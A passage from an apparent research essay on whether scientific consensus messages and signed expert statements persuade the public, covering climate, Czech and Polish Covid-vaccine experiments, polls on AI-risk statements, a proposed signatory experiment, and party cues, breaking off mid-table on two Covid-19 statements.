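Adding the 88% figure to the 97% message had no further effect on belief that climate change is a crisis (likelihood ratio 0.09), on worry (0.11), or on support for action (0.25). These ratios are much stronger evidence of no added effect than the earlier 0.62. The 97% message alone slightly raised even the belief that climate change is a crisis.

In Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Communicating Consensus Strengthens Beliefs About Climate Change*, Većkalov attributed this to people already expecting high agreement that climate change is a crisis. Participants had guessed 84% on average, four points below the true figure, whereas they had underestimated the 97% figure by twelve points.

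This is what we would expect from measuring information in bits. Suppose, with invented odds, that a reader sees a 1 in 8 chance that agreement on human causation is as high as 97%, and a 1 in 2 chance that agreement on a crisis is around 88%. The first message gives her 3 bits and the second gives her 1. As with a signature, the first can multiply the probability of any other belief by at most 8, and the second by at most 2. A message she was certain to receive couldn't change her beliefs.

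Only 44.5% of participants had underestimated the crisis figure. Most of the others had overestimated it, so the message gave them a reason to think scientists were less united than they had supposed. An average effect near zero could therefore include people moving in both directions.

Lack of surprise probably isn't the whole reason for the null result. If it were, the extra sentence should have worked better in China, where participants underestimated the crisis agreement by 13 points, than in Germany, where they overestimated it by one. The researchers found strong evidence that its effect didn't vary between countries. This fits their other explanation, that 88% still leaves enough dissenters to make readers hesitate. Researchers could test that explanation by giving different groups of readers different percentages.

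### When more agreement lowers belief

The experiment in *Learning from and about scientists*, by Reed Orchinik and colleagues, varied the percentage of scientists said to agree. The researchers asked 2,545 Americans to imagine that a survey had found 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreeing that humans are changing the climate. At each level, participants rated their own belief in this claim from 0 to 100. They also rated the scientists on each side for skill, meaning the ability to find out the truth, and bias, meaning a tendency to take a position regardless of the evidence.

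Among the 847 people who received no other information, belief rose by an average of 0.24 points for each extra point of consensus, so going from 50% to 99% raised it by about 12 points. For each extra point, participants also rated the scientists who agreed 0.15 points more skilled and 0.11 points more biased. Ratings of the dissenters rose on both measures too. This makes some sense, because near-unanimity can come from skill, bias or both.

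It is uncertain how much of the effect on belief was due to these judgments of the scientists. They accounted for a substantial share in the main sample and 40% in a second sample of 521 people, but only 9% in a third sample of 1,446.

The averages conceal a lot of disagreement. About a quarter of participants lowered their belief as the consensus grew from one end of the range to the other. The share who lowered it at each step was larger:

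| Increase in scientific consensus | Participants who lowered their own belief |
|---|---|
| 50% to 75% | 42% |
| 75% to 90% | 42% |
| 90% to 97% | 49% |
| 97% to 99% | 54% |

Some of this is surely noise. The average increase from 97% to 99% should be only half a point on a 100-point scale, and someone who moves a slider carelessly will often go down by more than that. But noise alone is unlikely to make more than half of the participants go down. People who lowered their belief also tended to lower their opinion of the majority scientists' skill. Changes in perceived skill and bias explained only 12% of the variation in belief, but that was more than party, education, age and trust in university scientists explained together.

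Such a fall can be reasonable. Suppose a reader starts out 50% sure that humans are changing the climate. She also thinks there is one chance in ten that climate science is a conformist field, where scientists would agree whatever the evidence showed. Otherwise the field is open, and scientists would reach near-unanimity only on something true. She expects these levels of agreement (the figures are invented):

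| | Chance of 97% agreement | Chance of 99% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Open field, claim true | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Open field, claim false | 0 | 0 |
| Conformist field | 0.2 | 0.6 |

If she hears 97%, her probability that the field is conformist rises from 10% to 18%. Agreement in a conformist field would leave her belief in human-caused climate change at 50%, so overall her belief ends up at 91%. If she hears 99%, her probability of conformity rises to 57%, and her belief ends up at 71%. The higher figure convinces her less because it makes conformity more likely, just as the ten unanimous witnesses were less convincing than three.

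Her belief falls only if she thinks 99% agreement is more typical of conformity than of a settled question. If she thought an open field would also reach 99% with probability 0.6, her belief would be 91% either way, and with a still higher probability the extra agreement would strengthen it. That higher probability is more sensible for a claim that scientists have tested for more than a century. A reader might also distrust the survey instead of the scientists, since 99% is the sort of figure a dishonest pollster would report.

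Even in the first case, 71% is well above the 50% she started with. A reader can therefore reasonably be less convinced by a 99% consensus than by a 97% one and still be more convinced than if she had heard nothing. The 54% in the experiment compared two hypothetical surveys, so the result doesn't show that telling people about a 99% consensus would make most of them more sceptical than they are now.

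The researchers also tried to make the agreement more credible. Some participants first read a paragraph about the long history and foundations of climate science, and others read one about the institutional rules that limit bias among climate scientists. The history paragraph raised belief in human-caused climate change by 2.4 points at a given level of consensus, about as much as ten extra points of agreement did. It also widened the gap in perceived skill between the majority and the dissenters. The paragraph on institutions had a smaller and less certain effect on belief. Neither paragraph had much effect on how biased people thought the scientists were.

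## Consensus messages on vaccines and AI

Climate change may be an unusually hard subject to change minds about. Most adults have heard about it for decades, and participants in the 27-country test already thought, on average, that 85% of climate scientists agreed. People know much less about what experts think of a new risk, so a consensus message could teach them more. Covid-19 vaccines were a good test of this in early 2021, and researchers have since begun to try consensus messages on AI.

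### What Czechs thought their doctors believed

In February 2021 the Czech Medical Chamber, which every doctor in the country has to join, emailed a short questionnaire about the new Covid-19 vaccines to the 70% of its members who communicate with it electronically. About a quarter of those emailed replied (9,650 doctors). Of these, 89% trusted the approved vaccines, 2% didn't and 9% didn't know. Sceptics may have been less inclined to reply, but vaccine uptake gives a better check on this than most expert surveys have. Later, 88% of Czech doctors took a vaccine, although no law required it.

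Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, asked 2,101 Czech adults to guess what share of doctors trusted the vaccines. The average guess was 61%, and the most common was 50%. Nearly nine in ten people guessed too low. Most people believed that doctors were divided, rather than united for or against the vaccines.

On 15 March 2021 the researchers showed a random half of these people three charts of the doctors' answers, covering their trust in the vaccines, their own plans to take one and whether they would recommend it to patients. The other half saw no charts. The researchers then asked everyone whether they had received a dose, in eleven further rounds up to the end of November.

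Two weeks after seeing the charts, people's estimates of how many doctors trusted the vaccines were 5 percentage points higher than in the control group. By July, when any adult could get a dose, the people who had seen the charts were about 4 percentage points more likely to have had one, and the gap stayed roughly the same until November.

The estimated effect was 3.5 points with the control variables the researchers had chosen in advance, and 4.4 points with variables that a statistical procedure selected. The estimates differ because the group that saw the charts happened to start out slightly less vaccinated, and only the second analysis took this into account. Both estimates have wide uncertainty, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about one to seven points.

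People might have said they were vaccinated to please the researchers, so a separate polling company asked the same panel about vaccination. Only two people contradicted their earlier claim to have had a dose, one in each group.

Between 70% and 75% of the control group had a dose in these months, so the charts led about one in seven of the people who would otherwise have gone without a dose to get one. They multiplied the odds of vaccination by about 1.2, or 0.3 bits. That is about the average effect of consensus messages on beliefs, but this effect was unusual because it lasted and changed what people did.

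Some of the persistence was inevitable, because people can't undo a vaccination. But only 9% of the sample had had a dose in March, and most of the others had to wait weeks or months for one, so the charts must have had some influence well after people saw them. The control group never caught up, despite government campaigns and a severe wave of infections in November. In the autumn, the share willing to take a booster was still about 4 percentage points higher among people who had seen the charts.

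### Why a measured figure could change behaviour

Someone who thinks that doctors are evenly divided has no reason to follow them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman is 50% sure a vaccine is safe. If it is safe, she thinks there is a 50% chance that nine in ten doctors trust it and a 50% chance that they are more divided. If it is unsafe, she thinks there is only a 5% chance that nine in ten trust it. Charts showing that nine in ten doctors trust the vaccine then have a likelihood ratio of 10 and raise her probability that it is safe to 91%. A neighbour who had already guessed that 90% of doctors trust it learns nothing from the charts. Bartoš and colleagues found the effect mainly among people who had underestimated doctors' trust and among those who had not originally intended to get vaccinated, though they call these comparisons tentative.

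She would have learned much less from a count of names alone. If the roughly 8,600 doctors who trusted the vaccines had signed an open letter instead, someone who believed that half the profession distrusted the vaccines could have read every name and kept that belief, because the Chamber had written to about 40,000 doctors. The charts also showed how many doctors distrusted the vaccines or weren't sure.

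Vaccination is also easier to influence than support for climate policy. It is a free choice that one person can make alone, so someone who is nearly ready needs only a small push. Support for a carbon tax depends on a person's views on taxes and on whether other countries will act, and scientists' agreement about the cause of warming does not settle those views.

The Czech result is puzzling because the charts raised people's estimates of doctors' trust by only 5 points, although the true figure was 28 points above the average guess. In the 2015 climate experiment, each extra point of perceived consensus was associated with about an eighth of a point more belief. At that rate, 5 points should hardly have changed anyone's mind. Perhaps a few people changed their minds a lot and the average hides this. Or the chart of doctors' own plans may have caused most of the effect, since a doctor who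 takes a vaccine herself bears the consequences if she is wrong. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because everyone in the group saw all three charts.

### The same kind of message in Poland

Polish researchers tried a shorter message later in the pandemic and got a different result. Czarnek and Kossowska (2024), in *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, first surveyed 699 Poles in December 2021. Respondents who thought more medical scientists considered the vaccines safe also worried less about the vaccines and supported vaccination policies more, with very strong correlations of 0.65 to 0.70.

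In an experiment the same month, they told some participants that 97% of medical scientists believed the vaccines to be safe, while a control group read that 97% considered oral hygiene essential for healthy teeth. The vaccine message raised perceived consensus by almost 10 points, and the effect was 7 points a week later. It had no consistent effect on worry, belief that the vaccines worked, or support for policies. A larger experiment in June 2022, with 1,051 people, added the vaccines' effectiveness to the message and asked about intentions to take a first dose or a booster. Perceived consensus rose again, but attitudes and intentions didn't reliably change.

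The survey's strong correlations mostly disappeared when the researchers changed perceived consensus directly. People who trust vaccines may assume that scientists agree with them, the same kind of problem Kahan had warned about in the climate data.

The June experiment also tested whether questioning people beforehand alters their response to the message, which the 2015 climate study couldn't do. Czarnek and Kossowska questioned only about half of their participants beforehand and found no sign that this changed the message's effect.

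The Polish results don't contradict the Czech ones as much as they seem to. Most of the Polish comparisons had between about 200 and 270 people per group, far too few to detect an effect of the usual size. By the time of the Polish studies, vaccines had also been freely available for months and nearly half the country had gone without, so most persuadable people had probably already decided. In June 2022, unvaccinated people questioned before the message rated their intention to get a first dose at 1.55 on average, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The Polish message also gave only a percentage, whereas the Czech participants learned that the doctors' own chamber had surveyed almost 10,000 doctors.

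An earlier American experiment, *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, reported that telling people about the medical consensus improved their attitudes to vaccines and weakened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. Its sample was small and unrepresentative. The Czech study is the strongest of the three because it followed a large representative sample for months and measured behaviour. It suggests that consensus messages work best before people have made up their minds, which would be encouraging for anyone who wanted to try such messages about AI.

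### Agreement about the benefits of AI

Opinion on AI is still less settled than on climate. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, begin by noting that AI has not become a strongly polarising political issue in advanced democracies. A single message can also shift views on regulating AI. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), a study of 2,142 Americans, found that giving some of them a positive account of AI's effect on the environment reduced their support for regulation.

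Two preregistered experiments have tested consensus messages on AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (*Science Communication*, published online February 2026) applies the gateway belief model to AI that serves a social purpose. People who read that scientists agreed raised their estimates of that agreement. Higher estimates were associated with more favourable beliefs and more hope, which were in turn associated with more support for AI research and more willingness to raise awareness. The route through beliefs was stronger among people who doubted that scientists can work together effectively, and the route through hope was stronger among those who thought they could.

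These are indirect effects, so Kahan's objection that the later links are only correlations applies here too. An indirect effect can also be statistically significant even if people who read the message are no more supportive overall than people who didn't.

The bigger limitation for the official is that both experiments test messages about expert agreement on AI's benefits, not whether people believe experts who say that AI is dangerous. Hope was one of the two routes to support, and a warning would presumably have to work through worry instead. Most people would also like AI to do some good, so it is easy for them to accept that experts agree it can.

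AI researchers have no 97% consensus on the danger either. An honest message about extinction would be something like "half of AI researchers put the risk at 5% or less", which might reassure people. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15% and the average 26%, compared with 5% and 16.2% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose question also covered permanent disempowerment. But the public's most common answer was about 1%, so the researchers' figure would seem low to some people and high to others. The message's effect would also depend on what people think researchers believe, and people may assume that researchers' views are quite different from their own.

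Americans also have less confidence in AI scientists. Daily Protein Science's *Public Perceives AI Scientists As Less Prudent Than Climate Scientists* (2025) describes a national survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in which respondents rated AI scientists less favorably than climate scientists and scientists in general. Much of a climate message's effect may depend on how people see the scientists, so a message about AI could be weaker. But a warning could be stronger if people think AI scientists are reckless, because they wouldn't expect it from them, just as they wouldn't expect a free-market economist to back a higher minimum wage.

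### Polls on the AI statements

Pollsters have asked the public about the signed statements, most often in 2023. In June of that year, Rethink Priorities presented the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction to 2,407 Americans and estimated that 59% of US adults agreed with it and 26% disagreed.

In a further survey, described in Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, researchers asked a new sample to explain their answers and sorted the explanations of those who disagreed:

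| Reason for disagreeing | Share who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Many people who disagreed with the statement objected to its comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Someone with this objection might still support action on AI, so disagreement with the statement is a poor measure of opposition to regulating AI. None of the themes in the responses concerns the signers. People who disagreed mostly argued with the claim and seem to have paid little attention to who was making it.

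The pause letter offers a better comparison, because pollsters described it in several ways. On 3 April 2023 YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that "more than 1,000 technology leaders" had signed a letter calling for a six-month pause, and asked whether they would support one. In a second poll, YouGov split people into three groups. One group's question left out the letter, and another's also mentioned opponents. Rethink Priorities then wrote a more neutral question, in which "some" technology leaders had signed and others disagreed.

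| Question | Support a pause | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll, more than 1,000 signers | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, second poll, more than 1,000 signers | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, second poll, signers and opponents | 60% | 21% |
| YouGov, second poll, no mention of the letter | 58% | 23% |
| Rethink Priorities, "some" signers and opponents | 51% | 25% |

The three groups in YouGov's second poll come closest to testing whether signers affect support. Support rose from 58% to 61% with a mention of a thousand signers and their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". With a thousand people in each group, a three-point difference could easily be chance. It is also smaller than the eight-point difference between YouGov's two polls, which used the same question about the same letter within weeks of each other.

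More neutral wording may partly explain Rethink Priorities' lower figure, as the organization suggests, but 20% of its respondents were neutral, and it recruited people from a different source. Support also varied with wording in the polls that AI Impacts collected, from 49% for a "legally enforced pause" to 80% for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development.

In another survey, reported by Wodecki (2023) in *Two-thirds of the Public Want to Pause Development of AI*, 25% of respondents in six countries said they trusted the pause letter more because Elon Musk had signed it. People are poor judges of what has influenced them, and the 25% needs to be compared with the share who trusted the letter less.

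More recent evidence comes mostly from special groups or from tests of arguments. At the March 2026 Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied, agreement with the extinction sentence rose from 93% to 96% after about an hour of talk and questions, and the average risk estimate rose by 6 points. Listeners who had heard little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. The event had no control group, but the result suggests that arguments may move newcomers most.

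Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about different AI risks on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. They also argue that the 2023 statements didn't mobilise the public, citing Google searches for "AI extinction", which stayed very low. Search volume is weak evidence about beliefs, since someone can read a warning in the news and take it seriously without searching for the phrase.

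In July and August 2026, Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reported that a case for safety guardrails appealed to both conservative and liberal men and women. The case began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moved to the Hugging Face break-in, and then to catastrophe. The findings come from focus groups, which are useful for finding promising wording but can't measure how much that wording would change national opinion.

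### Agreement is not persuasion

Suppose an organiser shows the official the 59% and says that the statement has persuaded the public. To know what the signers' names achieved, she needs a second number:

effect of the names = agreement with the signed text − agreement with the same text unsigned

The 59% who agreed with the signed statement don't show whether the names helped. If 57% would have agreed with the same statement unsigned, the names added two points, but if 62% would have, the names lowered agreement by three points.

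People may have agreed with the sentence before they saw it, or said yes out of politeness, because agreeing with a pollster commits them to nothing. The sentence is also mild, which makes it easy to agree with. In the same Rethink Priorities poll, 68% said they worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives. In its April poll, just 4% thought AI the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% who chose nuclear war.

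### The missing experiment

To isolate the effect of the names, researchers have to hold the text constant and change only who is behind it. Some have come close. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans the same policy message with different labels about its author, but the labels concerned whether an AI had written it. Brodeur and colleagues varied both the content and the source of their messages about energy and the environment. Field randomly assigned AI experts to read a passage by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that avoided existential risk. Each author came with a different text, so any difference in the experts' reactions could be due to the author or the text.

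Nobody appears to have published a randomised test that attaches different numbers or kinds of signers to the same warning about AI. It would not be hard to run. Researchers could use the extinction sentence and real subsets of its 2023 signers, so that no participant reads anything false, and randomly assign people to six groups:

1. No statement. This group answers the questions only.
2. The sentence with no signers.
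3. The sentence with 20 AI researchers.
4. The sentence with the 20 researchers and a further 180.
5. The sentence with 20 company executives.
6. The sentence with the 20 researchers, plus a measured figure from a survey, such as the median and the spread of AI researchers' estimates of the risk.

Comparing the second group with the first shows the effect of the text, and comparing the third with the second shows the effect of the names. The fourth group tests whether a longer list persuades more people, and the fifth tests whether it matters that the signers run the companies. The sixth is the closest equivalent to the Czech charts and might well lower people's estimates of the risk.

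The main outcome should be each person's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe by a given date. Half of the participants should also give this probability before they see the message, so that researchers can measure the change in odds in bits. Everyone should estimate what share of AI researchers would sign the statement, and say whether they support a specific policy with a drawback, such as delaying new models by a year. To measure behaviour, researchers could offer a small bonus that people can keep or give to a group working for or against regulation. Researchers should repeat the questions three months later, because the effects of climate messages often fade.

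The results could then be compared with how much evidence the signatures provide. If researchers' errors have a correlation of 0.1, 20 signers count as about 7 independent opinions and 200 signers as about 9.6. A reader who reasons well should therefore find the longer list only slightly more persuasive. If it had several times the effect, readers would be responding to the number of signers rather than the evidence they provide.

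If names have an effect of about 0.12 standard deviations, like the average consensus message, the experiment would need about 1,100 people in each of its six groups, or 6,600 in total. YouGov's first poll on the pause letter reached 20,810 adults in a day, which would be enough to detect an effect of 0.07 if they were divided among the groups. That sample would still be too small to detect an effect of 0.02, which is what the 27-country test found for climate policy.

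## Party cues, scientists' politics and rival statements

Some readers of a signed statement ignore the signatories' credentials and look for people from their own side. Steve Bannon signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, and a Republican voter who has never heard of Geoffrey Hinton may find Bannon's name the most useful one on the list. For that voter, the name is an elite cue. Elite cues are signals of where a party, leader or prominent group stands, and people use them as shortcuts when forming opinions.

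In the standard experiment on party cues, researchers describe a policy to everyone, tell a random half which party supports it, and compare the two halves' opinions. Tappin and Hewitt, in *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment*, write that perhaps hundreds of survey experiments have found that party cues influence opinions. In their own experiment on five American policy issues, about half the influence remained three days later, so people had probably learned something from the cue and not just reacted to it briefly.

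### A sensible shortcut or loyalty to the group

Following a party can be good reasoning. Suppose a voter would guess that she has a 50% chance of favouring a given bill, but knows that after studying the issues she supports 80% of the bills her party backs and 30% of those the other party backs. Her party's support for a bill then has a likelihood ratio of 4 for the claim that she would favour it after study, and the other party's support has a ratio of 0.43. Her party's support carries 2 bits of evidence, more than the 1.22 bits in the signature of an expert who is right 70% of the time. But the signature is evidence about how large a risk is, while her party's support is evidence about whether she would like the remedy.

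People may also adopt their party's positions to keep their standing in the group, a theory that *Partisan influence in suspicious times* (Robison, 2021) describes. Under this theory, partisans accept information that flatters the party and argue with information that doesn't. A party cue would then move them even if it carried no information about the bill.

Both theories predict that voters will move towards their party, so the standard experiment can't distinguish between the two. Researchers have had to look for situations where the predictions differ.

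If people use party cues as a shortcut in place of knowledge, the cues should matter less to people who have the knowledge. Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, ran two large experiments and found that information about the policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting people to think harder did not. This only partly supports the shortcut theory because, according to NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), some people may read the details of a policy to work out what their social group would want.

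The shortcut theory also seems to imply that people with the least capacity for thinking about politics should rely on cues most. Bakker, Lelkes and Malka (2020), in *Understanding partisan cue receptivity*, found no support for this. They found mixed support for the opposite idea, that people are most receptive to cues when they have both a strong party identity and plenty of mental resources, which they use to express that identity.

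Robison told some partisans that their party supported a change in tax policy or the privatisation of air traffic control. He told others the same thing, but added that lobbyists or donors had influenced the party's position. Partisans who follow their party out of loyalty should dismiss this insinuation. Those who use the party's position as a shortcut should take it seriously, unless the lobbyists are the party's usual allies or the policy is typical of the party. In the first three experiments, with about 5,000 partisans in total, the insinuation made people follow their party less. Where Robison varied the lobbyists and the policy, the effect was the same even when the lobbyists were usual allies or the policy was typical. Yet people still thought their party's arguments were better. A fourth experiment gave a somewhat different result. Neither theory predicts these findings very well.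 Robison suggests a third possibility, that people hate being used by self-interested leaders, whatever the policy's merits. The same dislike could make a warning from company executives less effective, even among readers who agree with it.

*Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* reports a test with 24 policy issues, 48 messages and cues from Donald Trump or Joe Biden. The leaders' cues often moved people more than the arguments did, but people responded to the arguments just as much when their leader opposed them. This contradicts a strong version of the loyalty theory, in which partisans dismiss any argument their leader contradicts. It is also how independent pieces of evidence should combine, with neither changing the other's likelihood ratio.

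Together, the experiments rule out the simplest version of each theory but do not show how much each contributes. This is partly because researchers can randomly assign a party cue but not a person's loyalty. *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship* (Coppock, 2025) makes a similar criticism of a book on partisanship. The book's experiments show that a party's support for a policy raises support among its own voters and lowers it among its opponents, but Coppock argues that they do not show the effects of strong party feeling.

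*Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* finds that cues also have less influence on issues people already care about. A party's first statement could therefore matter most on a new risk, which few voters have thought about. Officials may use cues better than voters do. In *Political expertise, ecological rationality and party cues*, state legislators used them to make much more accurate judgments than even the most attentive members of the public.

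### Scientists, parties and citizens as sources

A 2026 experiment on nuclear power compared scientists with parties directly. The subject suits such a test because American scientists' views on it are, unusually, closer to Republicans' than to Democrats'. In a Pew survey reported in 2015, 65% of scientists favoured building more nuclear plants. In a 2022 Gallup poll, 60% of Republicans and 39% of Democrats favoured nuclear power.

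The researchers recruited 1,634 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant guessed what share of one group (scientists, their own party or the other party) supported expanding nuclear energy. Participants then saw the measured share for at least five seconds, guessed again, and answered questions about nuclear power and science. Some participants read "atomic" instead of "nuclear", which made no difference except that they trusted science slightly less.

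People who saw the scientists' 65% raised their estimates about 9 points more than people who saw a party's figure. Among those who saw a party's figure, the change in estimates was about 7 points lower when the party was their own. The researchers had expected the opposite, and they compare the result to a backfire effect, in which a message moves people in the opposite direction from the one intended. But people may simply have been correcting their estimates. If Democrats saw something like Gallup's 39%, a Democrat who had guessed 50% was right to lower her estimate, because she had learned a fact about her party rather than rejected its lead.

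The results on persuasion are even harder to interpret. In one analysis, larger increases in people's estimates of scientists' support were associated with more favourable views of nuclear power, but in another they were associated with less favourable views. Participants gave their views only after the message, and there was no control group that saw no message. More conservative participants raised their estimates less, with a difference of about 7 points between the very liberal and very conservative ends of the scale. But conservatives like nuclear power more, and their initial estimates may have been closer to 65%.

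The sample was whiter, more female and somewhat more educated than the country. The three groups contained 687, 547 and 400 people, which is far more uneven than chance would produce if the researchers meant them to be equal. The experiment is decent evidence that people accept a figure about scientists, but weak evidence on whether scientists or parties persuade them better.

Ordinary citizens can also serve as a source. In a consensus conference, a representative sample of voters spends several days reading balanced briefings and questioning rival experts, and organisers poll them before and after. In *Are voters influenced by the results of a consensus conference?*, Sloman, Kupor and Yokum (2021) told participants how such a conference had voted but gave them none of the arguments. For example, support at the conference for "baby bonds", a proposal to give every American newborn a $1,000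 savings account, had fallen from 43% to 13%. When participants learned this, their own support fell from 70% to 47%.

That was the first of five studies, which had 1,359 participants in all. The third and fourth studies used separate groups, so nobody answered the same question twice. They also added a group that saw an expert poll with figures that Sloman and colleagues had invented. Each number in the table is average support for several policies on a scale from 1 to 7, where lower numbers mean more agreement with the conference.

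| Study | No information | Conference result | Expert poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third (254 people) | 4.31 | 3.95 | 4.28 |
| Fourth (360 people) | 4.59 | 3.94 | 4.29 |

Citizens who had studied the subject changed participants' opinions more than experts did, although in the fifth study the two had about the same small effect. One possible reason is that participants doubted the invented polls, one of which showed only 9% of experts supporting a $15 minimum wage. Most of the effect was on opinions about baby bonds and the minimum wage, and the conference never reliably changed opinions on foreign aid. Participants' politics made no detectable difference in any of the three studies that recorded them, but with groups of about a hundred people, those studies could detect only large differences.

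Boston College's *Mobilizing action* (2026), a much bigger project, describes four studies of about 55,000 people. Scientists and public consensus persuaded Americans to act in environmental, health and technology crises more than leaders of government and industry did. People were especially responsive when scientists and ordinary citizens supported the same solution. Organisers who fill a list of signatories with chief executives may therefore be choosing less persuasive people.

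### Do conservatives resist experts?

Conservatives trust scientists less than liberals do, and not only in the United States. *Trust in climate scientists is associated with political ideology* reports that, among 10,641 people in 26 countries, those further to the right trusted climate scientists less. King's College London's *Polarised trust in scientists driven by values, identity and politics* reports that the political divide in trust is wider for climate researchers than for researchers in any other field.

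Trust in scientists is still fairly high among conservatives. PsyPost's *Conservatives less trusting of science compared to liberals in the United States* describes an American study in which the most conservative participants averaged 4.93 on a seven-point trust scale and the most liberal averaged 5.75. The researchers also tried several messages tailored to conservatives, but none raised their trust.

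Conservatives' lower trust doesn't show that expert opinion moves them less, let alone in the opposite direction. Suppose a consensus message multiplies everyone's odds of accepting a claim by 1.24, the average effect in the meta-analysis of consensus messages. A conservative who starts at 30% rises to 35%, and a liberal who starts at 80% rises to 83%. Their odds have risen by the same ratio, but they are still almost 50 percentage points apart.

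Some experiments do find unequal responses. Toby Bolsen and James Druckman reported in 2018 that strong partisans on the sceptical side of the climate debate responded less to a consensus message, and the conservatives in the nuclear experiment also updated less. Sedona Chinn and Sol Hart have found that consensus messages can make people feel pressured.

Other experiments find little difference between parties, or find conservatives more responsive. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* tested ten well-known messages on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the effects varied little between parties. None of the ten raised donations to environmental causes. Dolan (2025), in *Liberals trust experts more than conservatives, but expert labels still matter*, describes a study by Rodrigo Reyes Cordova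 in which 1,054 American adults rated the accuracy of several claims. Conservatives rated the claim about human-caused climate change more accurate when it came from an environmental or agricultural scientist than when it had no source. Liberals rated it the same either way, perhaps because most already accepted it.

The larger studies mostly suggest that supporters of both parties shift their views in the same direction, and backfire effects rarely replicate. Officials can therefore expect a sound expert statement to persuade some conservatives, but not to close the gap between the parties.

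### When scientists show their politics

Readers can often find out what a signer thinks about abortion or immigration. *Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2025) examined the Twitter posts of 97,737 American academics from 2016 to 2022. Of these academics, 44% had taken a side on at least one of five contested topics, compared with 7% of ordinary American users.

They then tested whether this affects credibility. About 1,700 Americans each rated five invented scientists, whose sex, field, seniority and university varied at random. Each profile included a Twitter biography and a real tweet, which together marked the scientist as politically neutral or as a moderate or strong supporter of either party. The table gives the credibility of scientists with each political position relative to neutral ones.

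| Scientist's politics | All respondents | Democratic respondents | Republican respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | −11% | about the same | −26% |
| Moderate Democrat | −7% | about the same | −16% |
| Moderate Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strong Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

People rated scientists with stronger politics as less credible on average, and a second sample of 2,000 people gave nearly the same results. In a smaller test, 135 journalists, most of them liberal, rated a strong Republican 33% less credible than a neutral scientist and a strong Democrat only 5% less credible, though the 5% difference could be due to chance.

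Each political position had one biography and one tweet, so some of the 39% penalty may be a reaction to that particular tweet. The design also can't show that Republicans are more tolerant than Democrats, because the strong Republican's tweet may have been more provocative than the strong Democrat's.

Readers have good reason to discount a partisan's signature, since she may sign automatically. They should also discount predictable signers on their own side. Democratic respondents did not discount strong Democrats' signatures. These respondents may believe that Democrats are usually right, but their response looks a lot like party loyalty.

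Signing a statement about a risk differs from posting in support of a party, and studies of advocacy without party ties have found much smaller losses of credibility. In 2017 John Kotcher and his colleagues showed Americans a Facebook post by an invented climate scientist, who in some versions only reported a finding and in others urged action. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power. But in 2020 Risa Palm and her colleagues found that people trusted climate scientists less after reading that individuals or governments needed to change their behaviour. Floyd Zhang found that telling Trump supporters about *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden for president greatly reduced their trust in the journal and also lowered their trust in scientists in general.

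The pattern suggests that signers lose the most credibility when the text sounds like one party's programme. A statement like the one on extinction, which names a danger but no policy, should do little harm to a scientist's credibility, and a list with prominent people from both parties gives neither side an easy reason to dismiss it. Someone who signs a demand that one party has already adopted has less protection. Alabrese and colleagues found that even sharing research on a politically charged topic made economists less credible to some readers.

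Fear of losing credibility may also affect who signs. The 128 scientists whom Alabrese and colleagues surveyed expected a larger loss of credibility than the experiments found, and many were reluctant to share political views online. If scientists overestimate how much credibility they would lose by signing, some who agree with a warning will not sign it, and an official should treat a missing name as even weaker evidence of disagreement.

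*Science shouldn't be political* (2026) concludes that scientists should generally avoid political involvement, except in the rare cases where science gains more than it loses in public trust. That test leaves out benefits to the public, which may make a warning about a real danger worth giving even if it does science no good.

A much larger test of what raises trust is under way. In April 2026 a team registered plans for a *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists*, before collecting any data. One text corrects misperceptions about how far climate scientists agree. In another, a television meteorologist and a former Republican congressman explain why they stopped being climate sceptics. The team will check whether the effects differ by party and, for the best texts, whether they last a week. It does not appear to have published results yet.

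### Two statements on Covid-19

In October 2020, governments received two expert statements with opposite advice. Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard wrote the Great Barrington Declaration at the American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market think tank in Massachusetts, and signed it on 4 October. Ten days later the *Lancet* published the John Snow Memorandum.

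| | Great Barrington Declaration | John Snow Memorandum |
|---|---|---|
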